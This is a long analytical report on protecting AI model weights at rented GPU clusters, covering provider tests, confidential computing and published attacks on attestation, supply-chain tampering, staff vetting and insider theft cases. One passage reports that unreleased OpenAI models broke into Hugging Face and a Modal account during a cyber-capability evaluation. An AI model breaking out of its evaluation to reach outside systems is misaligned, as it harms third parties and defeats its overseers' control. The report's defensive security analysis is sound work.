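Even a lab that rents a whole data center needs to divide its internal network. Nanos and colleagues point out that a company with a data center to itself still has interns, consultants and outside collaborators whom it wants to keep apart. SL3's rule on dedicated machines also requires the lab to isolate its training run from its other jobs. If it does this with partition keys on a network that the provider configures, the mistake that exposed 532 machine names could expose the training servers to the lab's own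 less trusted users.

An earlier tenant can also leave a dedicated cluster compromised. Reinstalling a server doesn't replace the software on its network processor, which runs its own operating system. In a first check at a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server on which the tenant could reach that processor. A lab can avoid this risk by requiring new machines or a full reinstallation of the processor's software.

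A lab that runs its own site becomes responsible for most of the faults in the table. Nanos and colleagues note that labs which put their own hardware in a former cryptocurrency miner's building can effectively lock the owner out if necessary. The lab must then configure its own network keys and patch its own firmware, and it may have no more InfiniBand experts than a neocloud.

The tests don't rule out SL3 for a dedicated cluster or building. A lab can use them to decide what to check before it signs a contract, starting with the management network, the monitoring system and the provider's record of patching. If any of these is as weak as the worst examples in the tests, an OC2 or OC3 attacker could probably break into the provider and from there make progress against a dedicated site too.

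### How far to trust the results

SemiAnalysis sells research on GPU clouds to investors and the industry, so it benefits commercially from alarming findings. Its tone has also changed quickly. In August, Nanos and colleagues looked for signs that AI had increased the number of published flaws in common software and mostly found no significant change. In November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Monday* that cybersecurity was going through the biggest change in its history, and they described neoclouds as targets. The article also promoted SemiAnalysis's paid research on the demand for AI security.

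The individual findings still look solid. Version numbers and visible machine names are easy to check, and the providers' own conduct supports the results. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften its statement about visible endpoints because it might hurt the brand, but also said that the company's engineers had since fixed the problem. In every case, either the provider confirmed a fix in writing or the testers verified one, all within the 90 days SemiAnalysis allowed. When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors, which probably helped.

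After these repairs, the clusters where testers found the published faults no longer have them. It is less clear whether the providers have improved more generally, since many acted only after an outsider complained. In the 2025 round, SemiAnalysis sent providers its criteria in advance, and some patched critical flaws they had just learned about from it.

It is much less clear how common the faults are. The August article doesn't say how many of the 25 providers had each one, and the providers weren't a random sample. A company that lends a cluster to a well-known tester has some reason to be confident in it, which would make the industry look better than it is. Hurried test installations could make it look worse.

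A large customer gave a similar account in November 2026. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, described evaluating several leading neoclouds and finding only one secure enough to trust with customers' work. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) quotes him as saying that some "top" neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms or physical datacenter security practices". Prior suggests the exception was Nebius, because Databricks had chosen it as a supplier, but Wendell doesn't name it in the quoted remarks.

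Wendell's account is short and gives no test results, but it comes from a buyer who doesn't sell ratings. It also covers guards, locks and visitors, which a customer who logs in remotely can't test. These physical security problems may worry a frontier lab more than the rest of the complaint, because renting a whole building removes the other tenants but doesn't improve the provider's physical security.

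Remote tests also tend to find the faults that matter least to a determined attacker. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* describes Lava Labs' ranking of ten security risks to neoclouds and AI data centers. The top five are compromised firmware and hardware, weak internal networks, poor isolation between tenants, exposed management systems and supply-chain attacks. Lava Labs considers these hard to detect and able to affect a whole cluster. Slow patching comes last because it is the easiest to spot and fix. SemiAnalysis's tests covered patching well and tenant isolation fairly well, but they could reveal little about whether someone had already tampered with a provider's hardware.

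The testers also didn't try to imitate a state attacker. They didn't bribe a technician, spend months inside a provider's systems or use unpublished flaws. Passing these tests would therefore be almost no evidence that a provider meets SL4 or SL5, although failing them is enough to rule out both levels.

Even for SL3, RAND asks for much more than an audit run from a customer's account. Its benchmark includes physical security tests and testing by an elite, well-funded outside team that has access to the design and code and is told to test insider threats and focus on the weights. AI companies may privately commission such tests of their rented clusters. Published results for a hosted frontier training cluster, even with sensitive details removed, would be much better evidence than a rating of managed clusters for startups.

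## Whether a tenant can avoid trusting the provider's hardware

A tenant that can't tell whether someone has altered the machines it rents might try to avoid trusting them. In principle, confidential computing allows this by shielding data even from the machine's operator. Today's products protect data much better against a provider's administrators than against someone who can physically open the server.

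### How training on an untrusted machine would work

1. The chip maker burns a secret key into each chip at the factory and vouches for the matching public key. The protected hardware that holds the secret is the root of trust, because every later check depends on it.
2. When the machine starts, the root of trust checks that the maker signed the firmware. Each piece of software then records a digital fingerprint of the next piece before running it. This is called measured boot, and an altered operating system changes the record.
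3. The tenant sends the machine a random number. The chip signs that number together with the recorded fingerprints, and the tenant compares them with the values it expects. This signed report is the attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old one.
4. If everything matches, the tenant's key server releases the keys to the checkpoints and training data.
5. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and what it sends to the GPUs, and the GPUs encrypt what they send each other. The weights are readable only inside the chips and the GPUs' own memory.

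An administrator who copies the server's main memory then gets only encrypted data. Attestation would also help with the weak point in checkpoint encryption, because a server restarted with altered software would fail the check and not receive the key.

Nvidia's version requires a server whose main processor is either an Intel chip with the TDX feature or an AMD chip with the SEV feature, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Either feature isolates a virtual machine from the host's software, and the GPUs join that virtual machine. Frontier labs mostly rent bare metal, so a lab would have to add back the virtualization layer it had avoided. It could run that layer itself, but it would have more software to patch.

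The tenant still has to trust the chip makers too, and outsiders can check little of Nvidia's confidential computing system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes experiments on the system's only open-source component, a kernel module. For some of the others, the researchers could offer only reasoned guesses.

### What current chips offer for training

Nvidia's Hopper generation can put eight GPUs into one protected virtual machine, and the newer B200 adds encryption on the links between GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how this protection affects performance on one server with eight B200s. They work at Confidential.ai, so they have some reason to favor the technology, but they ran each job on the same machine with protection on and off.

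| Training job on eight GPUs | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The slowdown comes entirely from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Well-configured inference slowed by only 1 to 3 percent, and Nvidia bases its claim of minimal overhead on inference tests. If the 13 percent slowdown applied to a 90-day frontier training run, the run would take about 102 days.

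A real training run would probably lose more, because it needs thousands of servers. Turning on protection blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network card. Data for other servers has to go through the main processor instead, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Training servers commonly give each GPU a network link of 50 gigabytes per second, so protection could cut the usable network speed by four-fifths.

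This could be tolerable for checkpoints. If 8,000 GPUs share a 14-terabyte checkpoint, each sends 1.75 gigabytes, which takes under a fifth of a second. Gradients are a bigger problem because they cross the network after every batch. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across servers. They expect a new standard, TDISP, to restore the direct path, but the processor, GPU and network card must all support it. Protection also disables Nvidia's detailed profiling tools, which engineers use to find out why a job is slow.

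Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes it as the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. Nvidia says the chips are in full production. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, it also promises "near-unencrypted performance" at rack scale, but this is a vendor's claim and doesn't cover traffic between racks.

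A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have nearly 1,400 such racks, with about 150,000 GPUs and processors to check at every full restart. If one check in 10,000 failed for a harmless reason, each full restart would produce about 15 false alarms. The program of the CC Summit (2026), which includes a talk on Nvidia's solution for multiple servers, calls it a challenge to attest dozens of chips and switches as one system.

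It is unclear whether the racks in between, which pair Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processor, support any of this. An answer on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, explains that Nvidia fixed Grace's design before Arm had finished its confidential computing extension. But another, in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, implies that the larger Grace-Blackwell systems do support confidential computing. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, a list for one of its confidential computing products, includes the B200 GPU but no Grace-based system. A lab renting these racks should get a written answer from Nvidia.

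Rival accelerators don't offer an obvious way to avoid trusting the provider's hardware. Google runs an inference service on its own TPU chips inside hardware enclaves, but it does so in its own data centers, which doesn't help a lab that trains on TPUs at someone else's site. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't rely on the main processor, but it is built around Huawei's accelerators, which are hardly an option for an American AI company.

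### Laboratory attacks since 2025

A server's main memory sits on removable modules outside the processor. To protect large amounts of it, Intel and AMD use a simpler form of encryption than Intel once used on PCs. The same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, and the processor can't verify that the data it reads back is current. Several research teams have exploited these weaknesses with small devices placed between the memory and the processor.

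| Attack | Access needed | Hardware cost | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to the memory | $50 | Intel and AMD protection on older servers |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the host software | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD protection on newer servers, and checks that rely on Nvidia's attestation |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host software, with no visit | None | AMD protection and attestation |
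| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit and control of the host software | $159 | Intel and AMD protection on newer servers, and Intel attestation |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the most damaging attack on attestation. The researchers extracted the key that authenticates a fully updated Intel server's attestation reports, which let them produce valid reports for any machine, including one with no protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, so that a GPU job ran unprotected while every check succeeded. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost around $170,000.

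The devices used in earlier attacks on newer servers were bulky and slowed down the memory, which an operator might notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. After that, the attack needs only software. On an Intel server in its default mode, they could read another customer's protected virtual machine while its attestation still looked normal. A stronger Intel setting prevents this, but it doesn't stop an attacker from making their own altered virtual machine pass as a trusted one.

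Fabricked raises a different concern because it doesn't require physical access to the server. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*, it gave a malicious host full access to protected memory on AMD servers and worked every time. Firmware updates can often fix such faults, so a tenant needs to know how quickly its provider installs them.

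The chip makers don't plan to fix the physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel has indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable. In *TDXRay*, AMD also treats some side channels open to a malicious host as out of scope.

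#### Who could use them

Even an OC1 attacker could afford the equipment, but reaching the right server is harder. RAND's experts gave OC1 and OC2 attackers little chance of direct physical access to sensitive machines. An OC3 insider is the more likely attacker. However, a technician who installs a DDRop device on a lab's server still needs control of the server's host software. The lab runs that software on bare metal, so the technician would need an accomplice or a way in through the management controller.

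A thief may be able to forge attestation without access to the lab's servers. They could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to forge attestation for another machine they own. If the lab's key server accepts any genuine, updated Intel processor, it would then send the thief the checkpoint keys. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors in places known to be secure. This is practical for a lab that rents the same machines for months, as long as someone updates the list of accepted processors when parts change.

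The list of approved processors doesn't prevent every attack, because attestation shows what software a machine runs but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attacks in which a client checks a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The genuine report could even come from a processor on the approved list. Connections from a key server on the cluster's own isolated network would at least be harder to divert.

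Intel also signs its TDX attestation reports with 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, the kind that Valsorda judged likely broken after the NSA's December warning. If that is right, someone who knows how to break these keys could forge a report without opening a server.

### Why it matters that the host owns the building

Leaving physical attacks out of scope is reasonable for a lab that trains in its own building, because guards and locks can protect against what the chips don't. But a neocloud's tenant wants protection from the host, and the host decides who enters. The exclusion therefore leaves the tenant unprotected from people it hoped not to have to trust, including the technicians and the landlord's contractors. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and government-compelled access. Chuang and colleagues advise users that they "must ensure they trust their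 cloud".

Confidential computing is still useful in a rented cluster. It would stop many of the intruders that tests of live neoclouds suggest are most likely, such as someone using a stolen administrator login remotely. It also adds a second obstacle for a bribed technician, so it helps most in a dedicated building or lab-run site with good physical controls, where an attacker has to get past both. In a poorly guarded shared hall, a tenant that relies on attestation may send its keys to a machine that only looks safe, which may leave it worse off than a tenant that knows it is exposed.

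### Where the servers have been

Someone could also tamper with a server before the provider receives it. TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs, mostly in Taiwan, and other companies supply the memory. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble boards and servers, which may pass through a reseller before the provider's technicians install them. Failed parts often go back to the maker, and a repaired one may return as a spare. The table shows what could go wrong along the way. It is inferred from how such supply chains usually work and doesn't describe any particular provider.

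| Stage | Possible tampering | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Altered circuits or copied identity keys | Very little; a laboratory can take apart a few samples |
| Server assembly | Added parts or altered firmware | X-rays and electrical tests against a known good board; attestation for some firmware |
| Shipping and storage | Swapped memory or a planted device | Seals, serial numbers and a look inside |
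| Installation and repair | The same, with more time and better information | A second person, cameras and a check after each visit |
| Return and refurbishment | An altered part that comes back as a spare | Inspecting it as if it were new |

Component records list each part's serial number, its supplier and everyone who handled it. They can reveal that a part was swapped if the attacker was careless, but they can't reveal changes to the original part. A GPU can prove its identity with its secret key, but memory modules, cables and power supplies generally have only a serial number, which is easy to copy.

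Attestation doesn't reveal a device on the memory bus either, because the processor and its software remain genuine. Someone who opens the server and knows what should be there has a good chance of spotting the device. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 eight-GPU servers. If two people took 15 minutes to open, photograph and reseal each one, the job would take about 6,250 person-hours, or roughly three person-years. X-raying each server for an hour would take five machines, running around the clock, more than three months.

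A provider can't save much of this work by sampling. If it inspects 1 percent of its servers and someone has tampered with only one, it has a 1 percent chance of finding the tampered server. One may be enough to expose the weights, since any server that passes attestation can receive the checkpoint keys. The provider also has to inspect servers again after repairs, and a large cluster would need a steady supply of inspected spares.

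### What the SL5 draft asks for

Thiergart and colleagues ask chip makers for much more than today's products provide. The accelerator itself has to decide which parts of its memory the rest of the server can reach, and even someone with full control of the server must not be able to override it. On Blackwell, this isolation depends on the main processor, which the attacks above can defeat. The draft also requires:

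- encryption on every link between accelerators, which must verify each other's identity without help from the server
- firmware that only the manufacturer can sign
- tamper protection wherever data is readable, possibly including automatic erasure when someone opens the device
- a check that the organization has approved and signed every program before it runs on the accelerator

Checking programs one at a time isn't enough, because a compromised server might run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. For instance, one operation might copy weights into a buffer and another might send out the buffer's contents. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest having firmware enforce an approved order, or merging operations into larger programs and verifying each one as a whole. They don't know whether either approach is practical for training.

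Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Sampling makes sense because a design flaw affects every chip. The draft calls for physically inspecting critical hardware for tampering before first use and periodically afterward, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

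Under the draft's supplier rules, the neocloud must keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously and pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors, including companies it may never have dealt with. Outside developers with access to critical hardware also need vetting. Each critical part should preferably have several sources, but the draft allows other safeguards where the market offers only one. That exception will probably cover most accelerators. A US government program for trusted chip factories could help with some components, but a private company needs a government contract to use it.

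### What a provider would have to add

The next table separates measures a provider could start now from those that need new chips. This division is an inference from RAND's lists, the SL5 draft and the published attacks.

| Level | Available now | Needs new chips |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Attestation against a list of approved machines; sealed servers; a check inside after every repair; component records; prompt firmware updates | Probably nothing |
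| SL4 | Inspection of every server before first use; repairs under the tenant's supervision; a source code audit, if the chip makers agree | Confidential computing that withstands someone with access to the machine |
| SL5 | Requirements for suppliers at every tier; X-ray and electrical inspection; a stock of inspected spares | Accelerators that control their own memory, resist tampering and run only approved work |

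A neocloud could do everything in the SL3 row within months, and little of it depends on confidential computing. The work would mostly need disciplined technicians and a tenant that keeps its own list of machines.

At SL4, good guards can reduce the danger from the missing chips, but they don't satisfy RAND's requirement. Nvidia's Rubin might come closer to meeting it. StorageReview reports that Rubin encrypts every bus, but Intel and AMD also encrypt their memory, and the attacks still worked. A buyer should ask Nvidia whether Rubin can detect out-of-date data in memory and whether its GPUs can shut out a compromised main processor.

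The Task Force's target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. Rubin is already in production, so any feature it lacks will have to come in a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

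## Vetting and monitoring the provider's staff

Today's chips can't reliably protect weights from someone who opens the server, so an AI company that rents servers still depends on the people who work at the site. Vetting can keep out some people who would help a thief, and monitoring can catch some of those who get in anyway or whom an attacker recruits later. At most rented sites, the provider vets and monitors the staff, and the AI company has never met them.

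### Who works at a rented site

| Group | Usual employer | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | Provider | Open servers and carry away failed parts |
| Remote engineers | Provider or a contractor | Use administrator accounts for storage, networks and management controllers |
| Repair engineers | Hardware maker or its contractor | Bring in their own laptops, test equipment and spare parts |
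| Guards | Security firm working for the provider or landlord | Decide whom to admit and whose bag to search |
| Construction crews | Contractors and their subcontractors | Build something into a wall or cable route before the alarms work |

Remote engineers can probably do the most damage, because one account may give access to thousands of servers, and they can use it without passing a guard. Some may also work from other countries. Construction crews are easy to overlook, but at large sites they are often still building one hall after another has opened.

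The provider directly employs only some of these people. SL3 requires comparable security from any supplier whose staff could access sensitive material, so the provider's vetting rules also have to apply to its contractors.

### Five tiers of staff

The SL5 draft has an unusually detailed vetting plan. Thiergart and colleagues want each organization to assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to the protected models and critical infrastructure. These levels don't correspond to RAND's SL1 to SL5.

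Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a private version of the US government form on which applicants for security clearances list their past jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and crimes. An employer can check the answers only against sources that companies may lawfully use.

| Tier | Checks and monitoring | Obligations that the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits; rescreening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
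| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Giving notice of travel; accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same interviews; intensive monitoring; rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after they leave |

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Anyone else, including SenL-4 employees, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and everything they do must be logged. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must also approve operations on the weights. The organization can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers.

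These rules require many highly vetted people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and training. Keeping a pair on duty takes ten, and a site that needs three pairs for repairs takes 30. A two-person rule therefore gives an attacker more people to recruit.

### Why private vetting may not be enough

Thiergart and colleagues list whether private vetting is adequate as one of their three main open questions. A company can confirm a degree, search court records and call references, but a well-prepared spy would have clean public records, and the company can't look candidates up in intelligence files.

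A company cannot buy security clearances for its staff. According to a RAND report, a clearance requires a government sponsor, a need to know and an agency investigation. The government also keeps checking people after they are cleared. Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* describes automated, recurring searches of government and commercial data on everyone who holds a clearance through the laboratory. A private employer can see only the commercial data.

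The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, a later version of the draft's screening rule, therefore offers two paths. The first is a formal government partnership, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. The second is for AI companies to adopt the five tiers on their own, though information from the government would help greatly. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed that the government help the builders and operators of advanced AI data centers with screening and monitoring.

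Government vetting also fails sometimes. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied files from the NSA. He was working for contractors, at one point as a systems administrator.

#### Legal limits

US law allows background checks but regulates them. An employer that buys a background report has to tell the candidate, get written permission and share the report before rejecting them because of it. Federal law also bars most private employers from routine lie-detector tests, which intelligence agencies use. An employer generally can't turn away permanent residents or refugees for lacking US citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A neocloud without such a contract therefore has fewer ways to vet its staff than a defense contractor.

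Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether their monitoring is feasible in states with strict laws, such as California and Illinois. California requires notice and consent for reports on a person's character, and it gives employees rights over the data employers hold about them. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue over violations. A provider in Illinois would therefore need written consent from every contractor who uses a fingerprint reader at the door.

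These laws mostly add paperwork and legal risk. Anthropic's planned sites in Kentucky and West Virginia are outside the two states with these laws, but an engineer who administers the sites remotely may live in a state that has them. The draft also doesn't specify how to screen foreign citizens and staff in international offices to the same standard.

### What insiders have taken

No cloud provider's employee is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The closest well-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, who wrote software for Google's AI data centers.

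Ding's job at Google gave him access to confidential information on the company's hardware, its software platform and the models they supported, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarizes the 2024 indictment. Starting in May 2022, he copied files to a personal account for almost a year. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than 2,000 pages, covering Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that runs thousands of chips as one supercomputer. These were plans for machines that train models, and the charges didn't mention model weights.

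Google had several chances to notice that Ding was taking confidential files. He pasted text into a notes app and uploaded it as PDFs, which got past Google's system for detecting confidential files leaving its network. He spent five months in China while still employed by Google. On three days in December 2023, when he was in China again, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office. Google's investigators detected an upload that month, but Ding explained it away, prosecutors alleged.

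An outside event exposed him. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports that in late December, Google learned he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a Chinese startup. Staff then found the badge scans on security footage, 19 months after the first upload.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On that reading, he was an OC3 insider and not part of a state operation. The judge wrote that the trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal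 After IP Theft Trial*. The theft still went undetected for 19 months at a company with far more security staff than a typical neocloud, although terabytes of weights would have been harder to hide than documents.

The SL5 tiers would have forbidden much of what Ding did, but the rules on second jobs and travel depend partly on employees reporting themselves. Rescreening every 13 months might have caught him too late. If Google had screened him the day before his first upload, the next check would have come about seven weeks after the last upload in that series. Automatically comparing the locations of his badge and laptop would probably have worked better.

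Signed agreements and training provide even weaker protection. Weibao Wang, an Apple engineer charged with stealing trade secrets, had signed Apple's agreement and attended its secrecy training, according to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment.

Punishment may not deter many people either. Ding was sentenced to a day less than one year in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). A Chinese startup had offered him about the same amount for 13 months' work. He is appealing. Courts can be harsher. Chenguang Gong, who took more than 3,600 files from a company developing missile-detection technology, was sentenced to 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

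#### Recruited staff and false identities

Two cases outside AI illustrate the risk that outsiders will recruit a provider's staff. US prosecutors alleged in 2019 that Saudi officials had recruited Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who kept the site running. He could read users' private data even though his job didn't require it, much as a provider's storage administrator could read customers' data. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer support agents. Coinbase had caught some of the agents earlier but didn't understand the scale of the scheme until the criminals demanded a ransom.

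North Korea places remote workers in foreign companies under false identities, mostly to earn money. An accomplice in the target country often keeps the company's laptop at home so the worker can control it from abroad. The security training firm KnowBe4 hired such a worker in 2024 after four video interviews and a clean background check on a stolen identity. In 2025, US prosecutors described another case, in which overseas conspirators accessed export-controlled files at a defense contractor that develops AI equipment.

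| Case | What they took | Access they used | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | More than 2,000 pages on AI data centers | An engineer's normal access | 19 months |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | Data on more than 6,000 accounts | Internal tools he didn't need for his job | About 6 months |
| Support agents, Coinbase | Data on about 69,000 customers | Customer support tools | Up to 4.5 months |
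| Remote worker scheme, defense contractor | Export-controlled technical files | A company laptop in the US | Unclear; access lasted about 10 weeks |
| Remote worker, KnowBe4 | Nothing | A new company laptop | 25 minutes |

KnowBe4 caught its worker quickly because the new laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. A patient spy would have done normal work for months first. The other detection times are far too long to protect model weights, because a thief can carry a drive out in one visit, and a compressed copy of the model in the earlier example could be sent over a 10-megabit-per-second link in 28 hours.

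Someone has to be physically present to repair servers, so fake remote workers are mainly a risk among a provider's administrators. A provider can make it much harder for them to get in by requiring every new administrator to collect their laptop and login key in person. Hardware makers' staff need checks too. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee and that prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Both cases concern chip or server exports, not spying on customers.

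### Detection across company boundaries

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to detect an intrusion that involves several companies. Hugging Face reported it in mid-July. On July 21, OpenAI said its unreleased models had caused it during an evaluation of their cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported on July 30 that the models had also reached a customer's account at the cloud platform Modal.

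Hugging Face was the first to report the break-in and apparently the first to recognize it, but OpenAI could have acted earlier. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs weeks before the break-in.

Something similar could happen in a rented cluster. The provider might see a server sending unusual traffic while the tenant sees an unusual login, and neither might find its own observation alarming. Their contract can at least require them to share such observations immediately. Sharing wouldn't have been enough in OpenAI's case, because the company already had warnings and didn't act on them. The contract also needs to specify who must respond and how quickly.

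### Dividing the logs and alarms

There is still little official guidance on this division of responsibility. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a NIST draft that treats security as a shared duty of data center operators, tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on operators. The draft mentions insider threats but leaves personnel to a related initiative. The Foundation for American Innovation found no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft, so a contract has to define what counts as an incident. It also found that the networks linking AI chips lack points where anyone can inspect traffic.

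The table gives one possible division for a dedicated cluster or building. It is inferred from who controls what.

| Record | Who produces it | Who should get the alarm | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, cameras and visitors | Provider or landlord | Both | What a visitor did to a server |
| Repair tickets | Provider | Both, if a visit has no ticket | Whether the fault was real |
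| Management controllers and network processors | Provider | Both | Whether the tenant expected the change |
| Logins and programs on GPU servers | Tenant | Tenant | Changes below the operating system |
| Stored files and key requests | Provider for files, tenant for keys | Both | Who was really using the account |
| Traffic leaving the site | Whoever runs the boundary device | Both | What encrypted traffic contains |

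Many suspicious events show up only when someone compares these records. For example, a technician might enter the hall with a genuine ticket for one server and open the one next to it. The ticket and door log would look normal, and the tenant would see only a brief outage on the second server. If the tenant receives live copies of the provider's tickets and door logs, its software can detect the mismatch within minutes.

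The number of false alarms looks manageable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 48 unplanned interruptions a day at the rate seen in Meta's Llama run. If half required someone to open a server, staff would make about 8,800 visits a year. If innocent mistakes made 1 percent of those visits look suspicious, there would be about 88 cases a year to investigate, or fewer than two a week.

A dishonest administrator could delete the provider's logs, so the provider should immediately copy them to an on-site machine that the tenant controls. A gap in the logs should raise an alarm. The tenant's own logs could reveal how it trains its models, so instead of sharing them all, it can send the provider reports of hardware faults and specific security warnings. In a building with several tenants, the provider has to remove other customers' details from the logs it shares.

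### What this adds at SL3, SL4 and SL5

Recorded cases probably make insiders look easier to catch than they are. They include only thefts that someone noticed and disclosed, so they overrepresent careless thieves. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed inside important US networks for months or years, and that most AI companies don't have to report incidents. OpenAI, for instance, chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023. The lack of a public case at a neocloud is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

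A provider could add most of what it needs for SL3 within months. It would check identities in person, vet contractors to the same standard as employees, match every visit to a ticket and send the tenant live copies of its logs. These measures would probably catch an insider as careless as Ding and make false identities much harder to use. They would be less reliable against a technician with a clean record who takes a single bribe.

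At SL4, an intelligence agency can recruit more than one person, which weakens an ordinary two-person rule. Suppose a provider draws a random pair from 30 technicians for each of three daily shifts, and an attacker has recruited two of the 30. The chance that the two are paired on a given shift is 1 in 435, but the chance that they are paired at least once in a year is about 92 percent. Fixed pairs avoid this problem but let the attacker recruit both members of one pair. A better rule for a rented site is to pair each provider technician with an employee of the AI company, so that the attacker has to recruit someone at both companies.

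At SL5, the attacker may have placed an agent years before the provider signed its contract. Private vetting is unlikely to find such a person, so a provider would probably need government investigations as well as the escorts and isolated networks in the draft. A US top-secret investigation can take longer than the six months the Task Force allows for switching to SL5, so the provider would need cleared staff in place before the AI company decides to switch.

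## What providers and AI companies have promised about hosted weights

An AI company can't watch every technician and administrator at its provider, so it relies partly on the provider's written commitments. Outsiders know even less about a rented cluster and have to rely on the provider's certificates and the AI company's published security policy.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

Cloud providers commonly cite two audits, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report under rules from the American Institute of CPAs. The provider describes its own system and lists its security measures, such as closing a departing employee's accounts within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditors judge whether the measures are well designed as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether staff followed the measures over a period, usually three to twelve months.

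ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. A company assesses its own risks, goes through a list of 93 possible measures and justifies any it leaves out. An outside auditor then checks that the company does this in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

In both cases, the company chooses which sites and services the audit covers, and nobody has to try to steal anything. Some details of SOC 2 matter especially in a rented cluster:

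- Auditors can leave out suppliers. Under what accountants call the carve-out method, a neocloud's auditors don't test its landlord's doors and guards.
- The report lists measures that customers must take themselves. A lab that skips one has less protection than the report suggests.
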